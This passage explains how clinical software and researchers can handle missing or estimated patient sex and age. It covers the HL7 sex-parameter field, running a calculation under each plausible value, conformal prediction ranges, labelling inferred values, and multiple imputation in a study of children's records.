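HL7's *FHIR Extensions Pack* (2024) lets software record when the entry applies, add a comment, and link to supporting evidence, such as a hormone test or a list of the patient's organs. One patient can have several entries at once. A transgender man who takes testosterone might have "male-typical" for a haemoglobin test, with his hormone results as evidence, and "female-typical" for a mammogram. Gender identity has a separate field. HL7's *dicom use case* describes a PET/CT scan of a patient with a male gender identity and a "female-typical" parameter.

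"Specified" means that neither typical setting fits the patient in every context. HL7 then advises clinicians and software to use defaults that are safe for both sexes, discuss the options with the patient, or read the comments and evidence before going ahead.

The field stores a clinical judgement that somebody has to make. A clinician ordering a kidney test for a transgender man can specify which version of the equation the laboratory should use, but must first decide which suits him. If nothing is known about an unconscious patient, the correct entry is "unknown". HL7's examples of suitable evidence include organs, hormones, genetic tests and obstetric history, and a guess from a face is much weaker than any of these.

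Adoption is uncertain. HL7 classed the 2024 version as a draft. In March 2025 the US health technology office, ASTP, removed the field from its proposed national data set to comply with a presidential order on sex and gender, according to its *United States Core Data for Interoperability Draft Version 6* (2025). American hospitals can still use the field, but software companies have less reason to support it.

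### Run the decision under each plausible value

A missing value matters only if it could change what the doctor does, and software can often check this by repeating the calculation. Take the 60-year-old with a creatinine level of 1.2, whose kidney result is 69 if male and 52 if female. Suppose the patient's sex is missing and an estimator is 94% confident that the patient is male. A developer might average the two results:

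0.94 × 69 + 0.06 × 52 = 68

A result of 68 is 1 point too low for a man and 16 points too high for a woman. It looks reassuring because it is above 60, and the clinician cannot tell from it that a woman's result would be below 60. If the screen instead shows "69 if male, 52 if female", the clinician can see that someone must establish the patient's sex before ruling out kidney disease.

The same check can show that a question is unnecessary. With a creatinine level of 0.6, the results are 111 and 103. Both are above 60, so the patient's sex doesn't change the conclusion. In the first case, the clinician doesn't need the patient's exact age, because the two results fall on opposite sides of 60 at any age from 54 to 66.

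Sometimes the results disagree and nobody can settle the matter in time. The doctor then has to compare the harm of each mistake. Suppose a disoriented patient with a minor head injury needs a scan only if aged 65 or over. Scanning is the better choice when:

chance of being 65 or over > 1 ÷ (1 + harm of a missed scan ÷ harm of a needless scan)

If missing a necessary scan is 19 times as bad as doing a needless one, staff should scan when the chance that the scan is necessary exceeds 5%. They don't need the patient's precise age to decide this, and an estimate of "probably 60" would be a poor reason not to scan.

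Repeating a calculation takes almost no effort with a formula, but it is harder with a language model. Some models in Young and Matthews's triage study gave different ratings to more than one in ten pairs of identical descriptions. A developer would have to run each version several times to tell a real difference between versions from random variation. If the model is also given an image of the patient's face, changing the age in the prompt won't remove the age information in the image.

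### If the system uses an estimate

An estimate should come with a range or a probability, which the developer should calibrate on local patients. Of the patients the software rates as 90% likely to be female, about 90% should be female. The hospital can test this on patients whose sex is on file, but the photographs must resemble those the system will use. Results from passport-style pictures taken at a reception desk could be misleading for patients on stretchers.

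Conformal prediction is one way to produce age ranges without assuming that errors follow a bell curve. The hospital runs the estimator on, say, 999 patients of known age and sorts the errors by size, ignoring their direction. If the 900th smallest error is 12 years, the system adds and subtracts 12 from each new estimate. These ranges will contain the true age at least 90% of the time on average, as long as new patients come from the same population as the 999.

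GigaPevt's average error of 5.74 years would imply a margin of about twelve years either side of an estimate, so an estimate of 60 means "48 to 72". Any estimate from 53 to 77 would leave open whether the patient is older or younger than 65, so the software could settle that question only for people who look much older or younger than that.

The 90% average can hide poor results in a subgroup. Suppose 80% of patients are fairly well and 20% are seriously ill. If the ranges contain the true age of 96% of the first group but only 66% of the second, the overall figure is still 90%. The hospital can calculate separate ranges for the emergency department and outpatient clinics, because it knows where each patient is. It can't choose a range by ethnicity if ethnicity is also missing. For unidentified patients, the most relevant test group would be people who arrived without a name and were later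 identified, although a hospital might need years to collect enough of them.

For sex, conformal prediction can return "male", "female" or both, and returning both is a form of abstention. The software should also abstain when an age range crosses a clinical cut-off or when the picture is too poor. Developers have to build this in, since nearly all the programs in NIST's test returned an age even for poor photographs. Abstention won't solve every problem, because a program can assign high confidence to a "male" label that misleads a transgender man's doctor.

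Anyone who sees the value should also see that it is an estimate. The US data set described by ASTP includes the author of an entry, the author's role and organisation, and the time. Those fields could show that a program made the entry, but not that the value was estimated from a photograph. A useful label would mark the value as "inferred" and give the range, the model's version and the image it used. The label has to accompany the value into laboratory reports, research files and language-model prompts. If the receiving system has an age field but nowhere to put the label, the sending system should leave the field empty.

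The estimate also needs its own field, separate from the recorded value. If an estimate fills in a blank birth date, the next clerk has no prompt to ask for the real one. When someone finds the real value, the software should repeat any calculation that used the estimate and alert staff if the result changes.

Patients should be able to see and correct an estimate. A telehealth assistant could tell the patient, "I'm assuming you are between 48 and 72", and invite a correction. It should then save the patient's answer as self-reported and stop estimating. This helps someone who skipped the question by accident, but it depends on the patient noticing the mistake, so it can't protect someone who is unconscious.

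### Fill gaps in research data several times

Researchers working with thousands of old records usually can't ask patients for missing details, but leaving out incomplete records can distort a study. Li and colleagues examined the records of 5,309 children treated for staphylococcus infections at two Atlanta hospitals and found that ethnicity was missing for 30.3%. The children whose ethnicity was missing lived in neighbourhoods where an average of 57% of residents were Black, compared with 35% for the other children.

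Multiple imputation fills each gap several times instead of once. A statistical model uses the information on file to estimate the probability of each possible value, then draws one at random. If a child has a 30% probability of being Hispanic, about three in ten completed datasets will list the child as Hispanic. The researchers analyse every dataset separately and average the results. The variance, which is the square of the margin of uncertainty known as the standard error, combines two sources:

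total variance = average variance within the datasets + (1 + 1 ÷ number of datasets) × variance between their results

Suppose a researcher fills the gaps in a dataset five times, and the five versions show a difference between two groups of patients of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 percentage points, each with a standard error of 1 point. The average difference is 6 points. The variance within the versions is 1 and the variance between them is 2.5, so the total variance is 1 + 1.2 × 2.5 = 4 and the standard error is 2 points. If the researcher had filled the gaps only once, the reported standard error would have been 1 point, half as large. The probes used to complete the Skinmap atlas filled each gap once, so a study based on its labels could understate its uncertainty in the same way.

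Li and colleagues compared multiple imputation with three methods that give each child the most likely label. They hid the recorded values of 554 children, of whom 55 were Hispanic and 21 belonged to the "Other" racial category, and used each method to predict those values.

| Method | Ethnicity correct | Labelled Hispanic (true number 55) | Race correct | Labelled "Other" (true number 21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
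| Nearest neighbours | 91.2% | 14 | 83.9% | 1 |
| Random forest | 90.4% | 34 | 79.8% | 8 |
| Logistic regression | 90.1% | 18 | 83.8% | 2 |
| Multiple imputation | 86.6% | 51 | 73.6% | 30 |

Multiple imputation was the least accurate method, but its totals came closest to the true size of both small groups. Its random draws produce more individual errors, whereas always choosing the most likely label undercounts small groups. Logistic regression was right 90.1% of the time, the same as if it had called every child non-Hispanic. Although multiple imputation's totals were closer, only 16 of the 51 children it labelled Hispanic were Hispanic.

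The researchers created only one completed dataset because they were comparing predictions rather than estimating a difference between groups. The experiment therefore didn't test the method's main advantage, which is showing how much the missing values add to the uncertainty.

Multiple imputation usually relies on the assumption that values are "missing at random", which here means that among children with the same insurance, neighbourhood and other recorded details, those with a missing ethnicity are as likely to be Hispanic as the rest. If Hispanic families were more likely to leave the question blank, the method would undercount them, and researchers couldn't detect the error from the records alone. Li and colleagues tested the method only on children with complete records, so their accuracy figures may not hold for children whose values were actually missing. They advise researchers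 to report accuracy for each group and check whether their conclusions hold both with and without the imputed values.
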